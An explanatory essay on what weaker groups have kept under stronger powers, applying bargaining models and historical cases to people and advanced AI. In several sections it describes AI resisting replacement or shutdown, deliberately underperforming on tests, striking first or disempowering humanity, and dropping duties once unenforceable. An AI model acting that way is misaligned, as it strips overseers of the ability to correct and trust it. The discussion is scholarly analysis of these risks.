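# What weaker groups have kept under stronger powers, and what it suggests for people and advanced AI

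## What a group can keep, and why the question is asked about AI

Groups have often come under the control of a stronger group, through conquest, settlement, revolution or economic weight. Some lost almost everything. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians, for example, lost their land and their lives within about thirty years of the first British settlement in 1803. Others kept a good deal. The Swedish-speaking inhabitants of the Åland Islands have lived under Finnish sovereignty for more than a century and still run their own schools and pass many of their own laws. Historians, lawyers and political scientists have long studied why these outcomes differ. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken up the question more recently, because AI systems may become more capable than people, and people would then need to know what they could count on keeping.

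In any such relation, the stronger party is the group that could impose its will on the other by force or economic weight, whether or not it does so. The other is the weaker party. The weaker party's standing is what it can count on. Standing has several parts, and a group can lose some and keep others.

### The separate things a group can keep

| What a group can keep | What it amounts to | An example of partial loss |
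|---|---|---|
| Life | Members are safe from killing, and the group goes on existing | Slaveholders in the American South had a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, and denied them property, wages and the right to go |
| Subsistence | Enough food, shelter and care to live on, from land, work or rations | Russian serfs before 1861 fed themselves from plots on estates that they could not leave without permission |
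| Property and income | Land, goods, shares or pensions that the stronger party respects | Japan's feudal lords gave up their domains in 1871 and drew government incomes instead |
| Self-government | The group settles its own internal affairs, such as schools, courts and local law | Native American nations run courts and police forces on reservations, having lost most of their land |
| A voice in joint decisions | Votes, seats or vetoes in the bodies that decide for both parties | Puerto Ricans elect their own governor and have no vote in the US Congress, which can overrule the island's government |
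| Freedom to leave | Members can go elsewhere and take what they own | Jews who refused conversion in Spain in 1492 had to leave, and could not take gold, silver or coin with them |

Some of these things help secure others. People who can leave may get better terms from those who want them to stay, though only if they have somewhere to go. Property is safer when its owners have a vote on the laws that govern it. But keeping one of these things doesn't guarantee keeping the others, so "how much did the group keep?" rarely has a single answer.

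In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales sorts the possible losses to AI more coarsely, into two kinds. "Incapacitation" is the loss of people's ability to build good daily lives, with food, shelter and social ties. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without the other. An AI system seeking human labour might hire people, and one seeking to remove humans as a threat might only have to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Daily life could go on fairly well in either case.

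### Protection and power

A child who inherits a fortune in trust benefits from it, but the trustees make all the decisions about it. Ownership and control can also separate for whole groups, as they did for the Japanese lords. Protection can likewise come without power, so a group may be safe and well provided for while having no say in whether its protection continues.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is already a loss. Bales, drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, counts people as dominated when someone else holds illegitimate power over them, even if the holder never uses it. The power has to be illegitimate because some power over others is harmless. His example, taken from Amy Allen, is an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Allen's work points to two ways of drawing the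 line. On the stricter view, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit. On the looser view, it is not domination if they in fact benefit, whatever the holder's aim. An AI that paid people well purely for its own ends would dominate them on the stricter view but might not on the looser one. Some philosophers would deny that unused power takes anything from anyone. Even if they are right, a group that depends on another's continued goodwill can count on less than one that can defend its position, and that difference matters for the group's standing.

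*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the economy, between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares or government payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Economic growth could hide this change for a long time. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. People who had already lost their influence could do little to stop this.

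People often hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back, so delegation alone does not amount to either outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts a surviving humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous and still held formal authority.

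How bad this would be depends partly on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the prosperous version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people's share of wealth, prestige and authority shrinks without violence, and people keep at least some of their rights. It treats this outcome as compatible with cooperation between people and AIs. The disagreement is mostly about how much having a say matters to people who are otherwise secure.

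*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. People could keep control of much that they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They could also lose that control without any AI gaining it, if AI severely enough disrupted the systems they rely on.

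### What might restrain a stronger party

Four kinds of mechanism could explain why a weaker party kept something. Bargaining and reciprocity work when the weaker party can still help, harm or refuse, so that the stronger party loses less by making a deal than by fighting. Economic mechanisms work when the stronger party gains from what the weaker party produces or from property rules that both depend on. Legal mechanisms are treaties, constitutions and courts, sometimes with an outside power as guarantor, that give the stronger party more to lose by breaking a promise. Value-based mechanisms depend on members of the stronger party who care about the weaker one for its own sake.

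Writers on AI have borrowed from several of these. *Beyond Control* presents a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that AIs and people would gain more from repeated trade than from attacking each other. *The case for AI property rights* makes a slightly different appeal to self-interest, arguing that an AI that holds property under the law would have a reason not to undermine that law by taking what people own.

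### Why people ask this about AI

Advanced AI means AI systems more capable than people at nearly all the tasks that bring economic, military or political power. If such systems came to hold that power themselves, humanity as a whole could be the weaker party. People disagree about whether the history of dealings between humans is evidence about that case at all.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for concern that does not depend on any AI being hostile. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well in part because they needed people as workers and taxpayers. Even the regimes that treated their subjects worst depended on people, which somewhat limited how far they could neglect them. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to give its citizens representation.

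They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it affects. Misalignment differs from loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but developers might also keep an unaligned one under control with strong enough safety measures. Loss of control is severe when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report of the same year.

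A common argument holds that a misaligned AI would seek power because money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. Bales accepts this as a reason to take the danger seriously, but points out that the argument concerns power to do things, which one party can gain without taking it from another. Someone who invents a better mining method, for example, may leave everybody with more metal. People lose out if the AI seizes resources or uses up a limited stock, or if it uses its new power to rule people or make the world less hospitable to them.

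Much then depends on how broad the AI's goals are. A trading system that only advises on one purchase within the next minute has little use for control over civilisation. One built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales considers the kind of goals AI systems will have an open empirical question, but he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

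Takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. Its speed affects how long people can offer AI something it wants or threaten it. Bales describes a middle range of capability in which AI could rule people and would still have a reason to, because it wanted their labour or feared their resistance. Less capable AI could not rule people. Far more capable AI would gain little from human work and have little to fear from resistance, so it would lose one reason to rule people but also one reason to keep them from harm. A slow takeoff might prolong the middle stage, in which people would have some bargaining power and AI would have some reason to take it away. Bales leaves open whether this stage would occur at all, since any AI strong enough to rule people might already have no use for them.

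### One dominant AI or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. If one AI held that position, no rival could help people against it, and people's standing would depend on the AI's goals and whatever constraints its makers had built in.

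If there were several competing AIs, people might ally with some against others. People might also control less capable AIs of their own, which would narrow the gap between them and the stronger ones. Bales argues that an AI would then face a real risk of retaliation if it used force, and might find it safer to trade for human labour. AIs that respected human flourishing could also build institutions that restrained the others.

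Having many AIs does not guarantee any of this. The AIs might cooperate with one another more easily than with people, or the most capable few might decide everything. Bales also cites research by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries lowered the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners could raise it, because each country then depended less on peace with any particular one. Applied to AI, this would mean that trade would do most to prevent conflict if there were only one advanced system rather than many. But the finding is about states of roughly comparable kinds, and a single system that needed nothing from people would have no trade to protect.

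### AI in late 2026

No public model was advanced AI in this sense at the end of 2026, but AI was improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate,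 the length would grow eightfold in a year. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

An AI that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

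The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary employment. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November 2026. The previous version scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

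Economies still depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US output and labour's share at around 60%, where it had stayed for more than a century. People also still decided who could use AI and for what. Anthropic, for example, set the terms of access to its models and redirected many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable ones. But people's control over such products is only weak evidence about whether they could control a system far more capable than its makers.

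Some forecasters expect the present position to be brief. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They published in haste and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion. Much depends on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to choices such as which line of research to pursue, where success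 is slow to confirm and harder to train for.

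## Bargaining power, and promises made before it shifts

A weaker party can bargain if it might still win a fight, or could at least inflict serious losses on the stronger one. Political scientists have a simple model of how much such a party can expect to keep. They developed it to explain wars between states, but it applies to any two groups that could settle a dispute by force.

### The bargaining model

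The standard version comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why two sides sometimes fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or wealth the war ends with.

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and the winner of a fight would take all of it. The weaker side wins with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting destroys value worth *cw* to the weaker side and *cs* to the stronger. On average, then, a fight is worth *p* − *cw* to the weaker side and 1 − *p* − *cs* to the stronger. The weaker side will prefer any peaceful share above *p* − *cw*, and the stronger side will prefer peace as long as the weaker side's share is below *p* + *cs*. Both sides prefer any share between those two figures to fighting. The gap between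 the figures equals the total value that fighting would destroy, so there is room for a deal if fighting would destroy any value.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each party more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. This assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide whatever they are arguing about.

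The costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize, so a stronger party that wants little from the weaker one has a high *cs* even if it would lose few soldiers. A group with no chance of winning can still keep a share of up to *cs*, because the stronger party would gain nothing on balance by fighting for it. Some small peoples in deserts and mountains probably kept their independence more for this reason than through their own strength.

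### When the balance shifts

If *p* is 0.4 and both costs are 0.1, the weaker side will refuse anything below 0.3 and can keep at most 0.5. Suppose the two sides agree on 0.4.

Suppose *p* falls to 0.05, because the stronger side has grown or found better weapons. The weaker side can now hold at most 0.15. The stronger side has 0.6 if it keeps its word, but can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 if it fights. It may not need to fight, because it could demand a new agreement that left the weaker side with 0.1, and the weaker side would do better to sign than to resist.

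This is a commitment problem. Both sides would like the promise of 0.4 to last, since it prevents a war today. But the weaker side can't believe it, because the stronger side will later gain by breaking it.

A weaker side that expects its power to fall has a reason to fight early. For example, a territory might yield 1 a year for ten years. A war in the first year would decide who gets all ten years' yield, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting. If the weaker side's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.4, fighting at once is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it. If it waits and *p* drops to 0.05 after the first year, it can hold at most 0.15 a year from then on, or 1.35 over the remaining nine years. Even if the stronger side handed over the entire first year's yield, the weaker side would get only 2.35, so it does better to fight. Both sides would do better still with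 a dependable promise of 0.4 a year, which would give the weaker side 4 and the stronger side 6, compared with 3 and 5 from war.

A slower decline is easier to manage. If *p* fell only to 0.35 in the second year, the weaker side could still expect (0.35 − 0.1) × 9 = 2.25 from fighting then, so giving it a little more than 0.75 in the first year would make waiting worthwhile.

Scholars had long said that a declining power might rationally attack a rising one. Fearon added that the decline alone does not explain the war. The rising side would rather not be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later, but nobody can hold it to those promises.

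Bargains can also fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. If both parties in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no split could satisfy both. A third possible cause is a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, since rulers can usually compensate each other in other ways, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems too. Fearon also mentions, but sets aside, wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while other people suffer the losses.

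### Six hundred treaties

Between 1784 and 1911 the United States signed about 600 treaties and agreements with Native American nations. They are an unusually long record of one stronger party bargaining with many weaker ones while its own power grew. In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling compared the wording of these texts statistically and found that he could place them on a single scale, from mild to harsh, according to how much land and other resources the Native signatories gave up.

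Spirling found that the important change in agreements between the United States and Native nations came in the 1820s, when an increasingly powerful United States began to demand more. Historians often treat 1871 as a turning point, because in that year Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations. The House of Representatives, which had no vote on treaties, gained a say in the agreements that replaced them. Its members answered to different voters, so the terms might well have changed, but Spirling found little sign that they did. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the prices paid for Native land, Wood (1992) similarly concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less.

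In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, a summary of his work, Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. That goes somewhat further than his evidence. The 1871 reform changed who negotiated for the stronger party but gave Native nations no new court, ally or veto, so it is a poor test of arrangements that provide one. American courts have since enforced some of the treaties. The treaty texts also record only what the United States promised. It didn't always deliver, so what Native nations received may have declined faster than the terms did.

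The timing alone also cannot separate the effect of American strength from the effect of American demand for land. Settlers wanted much more land in the 1820s than in the 1780s. In the model, this has a similar effect to a military advantage, because the losses from a war seem smaller when the land is more valuable.

### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

A weaker side can avoid a war by accepting a harsher treaty. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why there was still so much fighting. Their 1994 paper, *Raid or Trade?*, models a choice between taking land by force and negotiating for it, which depends on the relative cost of each.

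In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Native nations far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, there were more battles than treaties. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army that the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia, and many preferred to buy. Afterwards, they could leave the fighting to professional soldiers funded by taxpayers elsewhere.

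Fearon set aside this kind of case. The cost of a war restrains a stronger party only to the extent that it falls on whoever makes the decision. If a war would cost the United States 0.1 but the settlers pressing for it would bear only 0.02, a Native nation with a 0.05 chance of winning can hold 0.07 against the settlers' demands. It could hold 0.15 if the settlers bore the whole cost.

But a lower cost of fighting does not fully explain the battles. It should have led to even worse treaties for Native nations, which both sides would still have preferred to war. Something must also have stopped them from agreeing. One plausible reason is that Native leaders had seen the government break earlier promises and no longer thought a new one worth much. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Anderson's later work offers another explanation, that the standing army needed someone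 to fight. Railways and gold rushes also arrived in the same decades, so the army's part in the change is hard to measure.

*Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020), which builds on Anderson and McChesney's analysis, points out that dealings short of war could still be coercive, so the earlier phase was not one of free exchange. The two data sets together support this. Treaties were still far more common than battles in the 1820s and 1830s, but by Spirling's measure their terms were getting worse, which a count of battles would not show.

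### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

Some Native nations had earlier held a kind of bargaining power that a two-sided model leaves out. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, lived between the British colonies and New France. Either empire would have faced a much harder war if the confederacy had joined the other.

In 1701 the Haudenosaunee made peace with the French and their Native allies at Montreal, renewed their friendship with the English at Albany, and promised to stay out of the two empires' wars. For most of the next half-century, both sides courted them with gifts and trade. Their neutrality was never complete, and some Mohawks fought alongside the British. But the policy worked without relying on either empire's generosity, because each worried about what the other would gain. Having a possible ally improved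 the Haudenosaunee's chances in a fight and made attacking them more damaging to the attacker, and both effects helped them keep more of what they had.

Britain's victory in the Seven Years' War forced France to give up Canada in 1763. Even before the peace treaty, the British commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, had cut back on gifts to Native nations and restricted their supply of gunpowder. In 1763, many of these nations, along with many Senecas from the Haudenosaunee, attacked British forts in what became known as Pontiac's War. They had several grievances, but the timing fits a decision to fight before their position got worse. The war had some effect. Britain resumed giving presents, and the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which officials had already begun to prepare, reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Native nations. The Proclamation also allowed only the Crown to buy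 Native land, which protected the owners from fraudulent private deals but left them with a single buyer.

Rivalry returned with the American Revolution, but this time it split the confederacy. Most Oneidas and Tuscaroras sided with the Americans, and most of the others with Britain. In 1783 Britain made peace without mentioning its Native allies, and the next year American commissioners at Fort Stanwix demanded large areas of land. A decade later the Americans were less confident, because they were at war with other Native nations in the Ohio country and British troops still occupied forts on American soil. In the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States gave part of the land back to the Senecas.

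Britain stopped giving military help to Native nations in the United States after the War of 1812, and Spain agreed to cede Florida in 1819. So when treaty terms began to worsen in the 1820s, Native nations east of the Mississippi had no rival power left to turn to. This loss of alternatives may explain some of the worsening that Spirling attributes to growing American strength.

### Why people and AIs might fail to agree

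In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. People would begin as the stronger side and expect to become the weaker one. That would give them a reason to strike early, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first.

Goldstein gives three reasons why a bargain might fail. The first is that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win a war, since people and AIs have never fought one. People can't work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and even its developers have limited insight into how it will pursue its goals. People might also be too confident. Someone who thinks AIs will always be docile will be certain that humanity would win and see no need to bargain.

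This argument is weaker than it looks in one respect, because developers can test copies of an AI as often as they like, whereas a general can't run an enemy army through thousands of test battles. But the results will mislead developers if the AI can tell it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

His second reason is the shift in power. Developers can make AI models more capable by training them with more data and computing power, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep doing so. Goldstein adds that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and that AIs may come to improve themselves. He cites research suggesting that sudden shifts are more likely to lead to war than gradual ones, as in the ten-year example above. A test score can jump even when ability is improving steadily, if the test gives credit only for perfect answers. But even without sudden jumps in ability,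 the pace of improvement METR has measured would be a fast shift by the standards of any past rivalry.

Some bargains shift power between the parties. A state that gives up high ground to settle a dispute is easier to attack in the next one. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in agreements about whether people can switch an AI off or how far it may improve itself. Whichever side gave way would be weaker in every later negotiation, and a compromise would reduce that shift but not remove it.

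The third reason concerns limits on a war that has already begun. Enemies often observe limits they never agreed to, such as stopping at a river, sparing civilians or avoiding poison gas, because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein represents this as a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they both hold back and 0.1 if they both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it expects the other to do so too. Human enemies can form that expectation because each has cities and civilians to lose. An AI might have neither, and the data centres it runs on might stand inside human cities.

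Goldstein's remedies, which follow from these causes, include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade between people and AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But he restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. People who step on anthills do not bargain with the ants, because the ants have almost no chance of winning a fight and can do people almost no harm. In Fearon's terms, both *p* and *cs* are close to zero.

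### A game between people and AIs

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make the case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. A company will want to replace an AI that pursues goals of its own, since every hour the AI spends on them is an hour of lost work. The AI will want to prevent this. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

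They treat people as one player and AIs as another. Each can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same holds for people. Each side therefore attacks and gets 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had ignored each other. The amounts are invented, and only their order matters here. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

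Proposals for AI rights often start from the possibility that AIs can suffer, and would protect them from the worst treatment, such as needless deletion. Salib and Goldstein ask whether such rights would also make people safer. AIs would still have to work for their owners, but on better terms. If people exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, the payoffs with these rights might be 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for people. The AIs would then do better by obeying than by attacking, and people would do better by exploiting the AIs than by ignoring them, so peace can hold.

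But this holds only for some payoffs. People must give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, and keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile for themselves. They can do both if a one-sided attack brings 5,000, but not if it brings 3,999, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Oddly, people are also safe only as long as they keep exploiting the AIs, because the AIs would do better to attack if people ignored them instead.

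Anything these rights give to AIs comes out of what people would otherwise have, so the more generous the rights, the more people would be tempted to withdraw them. People who expected AIs to become more powerful would also be tempted to attack them before that happened. An AI that understood this would have little reason to rely on the promise.

### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein instead favour giving AIs the rights to contract, own property and sue, which companies already have. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then go on making similar exchanges.

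In the paper's example, each exchange brings each side 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than 5,000. Because trade creates new wealth, neither side has to give anything up for the other to benefit, which makes the promise easier to believe.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed to outweigh an attack. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, their total value has a ceiling. At 0.06% per exchange the ceiling is 5,000, and at any higher rate no number of exchanges can outweigh an attack. The payoffs are made up, so the exact rate means little. But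 small gains from trade will restrain only a party that cares about the distant future and expects the trade to last that long.

Even then, peace is not guaranteed. Each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but by attacking first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because the grant would be more convincing when people have little to gain from it.

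They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both results come from people of similar abilities who could not have replaced their trading partners with copies of themselves.

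### If AIs stop gaining from trade

All of this depends on trade remaining worthwhile to the AIs, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. People could sell AIs land, energy or computers, and for a while the AIs might lose less by buying these than by fighting a war that destroyed some of them. But once the AIs had bought what they wanted, they would no longer have this reason for peace. The United States' land purchases had the same weakness. Each treaty gave the government a reason to deal peacefully until it had the land, and left the sellers with less to offer next time.

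Lasting peace would therefore require human work to stay useful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think this is possible even if AIs do every job better than people, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for more valuable work.

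The argument fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People need little computing power to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy would do better to do the work itself and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Land could raise the same problem. Comparative advantage shows that hiring people can be better than leaving them idle, but not that it is better than taking the land and energy they live on. For that, their work would have to be worth more to the AI than its net gain from removing them.

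People could try to make sure that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack, which would hurt AIs far more than people. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would also help. In Fearon's model such measures raise *cs*, and with it the share the weaker side can hold. They would do little against an AI that could disable them before it attacked.

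The rights could also help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on better hardware or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to report what they used their computing power for, and could not copy themselves freely or improve themselves without human oversight. They argue that the rights would still be worth granting, because without them even a moderately powerful AI would attack. If an AI could already defeat humanity with little loss to itself, they think granting it rights would not save us.

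The duties have the same weakness as the promise of 0.4. An AI might accept them while people could enforce them, but would have a reason to drop them once people no longer could.

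## Being useful to the stronger party

A group that cannot win a fight may still keep something if the stronger party depends on its work. People soon stop producing if they expect to lose everything they make, so a stronger party that wants their output has a reason to leave them part of it.

### How much a ruler would take

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson, compares two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits take all they can and move on, which leaves people no reason to invest or produce. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other bandits out and takes a regular share as a tax. The bandit and the people can both be better off. A ruler who expects to live off future production has a reason to limit what he takes now and to keep the peace so that people produce more. Olson called this stake in what people produce an encompassing interest.

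Suppose the people of a valley produce 1 unit a year when untaxed and 1 − *t* units when the ruler taxes them at rate *t*. The ruler then collects *t*(1 − *t*) units a year.

| Tax rate | People produce | The ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half of what people produce. People keep the other half, which is only a quarter of what they would have had without the ruler.

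Whether a ruler gains from seizing the whole harvest depends on how long they expect to hold power. Once a harvest of 0.5 is in, the ruler could take all of it and gain an extra 0.25, but people might then stop planting. Keeping to the tax is therefore better for a ruler who expects to hold the valley for at least two more harvests, while one who expects to lose power within months does better to take everything.

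The ruler will also compare the 0.25 with what the valley would yield without its people. If sheep would bring in 0.3 a year, after the cost of driving the people out, the ruler gains by removing them. The valley would produce less than before, but the ruler never received the other half of the people's output. A fixed tribute might save them. If they owed 0.35 whatever they grew, they would keep the rest and have a reason to produce the full 1. But they would have to trust the ruler not to raise the tribute after seeing the bigger harvest, so the commitment problem returns.

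The economics blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both ruled for decades, and both took grain from the countryside during famines that killed millions of the people who grew it. They wanted rapid industrialisation more than a steady income from farmers. In China, officials also exaggerated the harvests, so the state demanded grain that didn't exist. A ruler's long time horizon does little to protect people if the ruler has other priorities or misjudges how much they can spare.

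### Farmers in north China and hunters in Tasmania

By 1230 Mongol armies had conquered much of north China. According to later sources, some people at the court of the Great Khan Ögedei thought the Chinese farmers useless and wanted to turn their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser, replied that taxes on land, trade, salt, alcohol and iron could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver a year, as well as silk and grain. Ögedei let him try. The first year's revenue matched his forecast, and Ögedei gave him a leading post in the administration.

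The story comes from a memorial inscription and from the official history of the Mongols' Yuan dynasty, compiled in 1370. The historian Igor de Rachewiltz used both in his study of Yelü's life. Memorial inscriptions are written to praise the dead, so the story may exaggerate how serious the plan to clear the farmland was, or how much Yelü did to stop it, but the tax system was real.

It came too late for many people. A Mongol census in the mid-1230s counted fewer than two million households in a region where the previous dynasty had counted more than seven million in 1207. Some of the missing had fled or become dependants of Mongol commanders, but war and famine had killed a great many. Taxes didn't stay moderate. By 1238 north China owed 1.1 million ounces of silver a year. A merchant named Abd al-Rahman then offered to collect twice as much in return for control of the taxes, and Ögedei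 accepted over Yelü's protests. A tax contractor has less reason than a ruler to care about harvests ten years away.

British settlers in Tasmania had little use for Aboriginal people's labour. They wanted grassland for sheep, and the government sent them convicts to do the work. They took the land quickly. According to the historian Lyndall Ryan, the colonial population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, by which time the colony had some 200,000 sheep. The Aboriginal population had probably been between 3,000 and 8,000 before the British arrived.

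In Tasmania's Black War, from the mid-1820s to the early 1830s, colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. Disease and the abduction of women and children also reduced the Aboriginal population. George Augustus Robinson, a negotiator employed by the government, then persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where most died of disease. Forty-seven people were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

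Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, although many books have claimed that they died out with a woman named Truganini in 1876. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island, lived until 1905 and has many descendants. Other Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

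The seal hunters had abducted or bargained for many of these women, partly because the women were skilled at catching seals and seabirds. Those skills gave the hunters a reason to keep the women alive, but many lived in conditions close to slavery.

### Muslim traders in India's medieval ports

North China and Tasmania differed in too many ways to show the effect of usefulness alone. For one thing, millions of farmers are much harder to remove than a few thousand hunters. Comparing many towns within one region gives better evidence.

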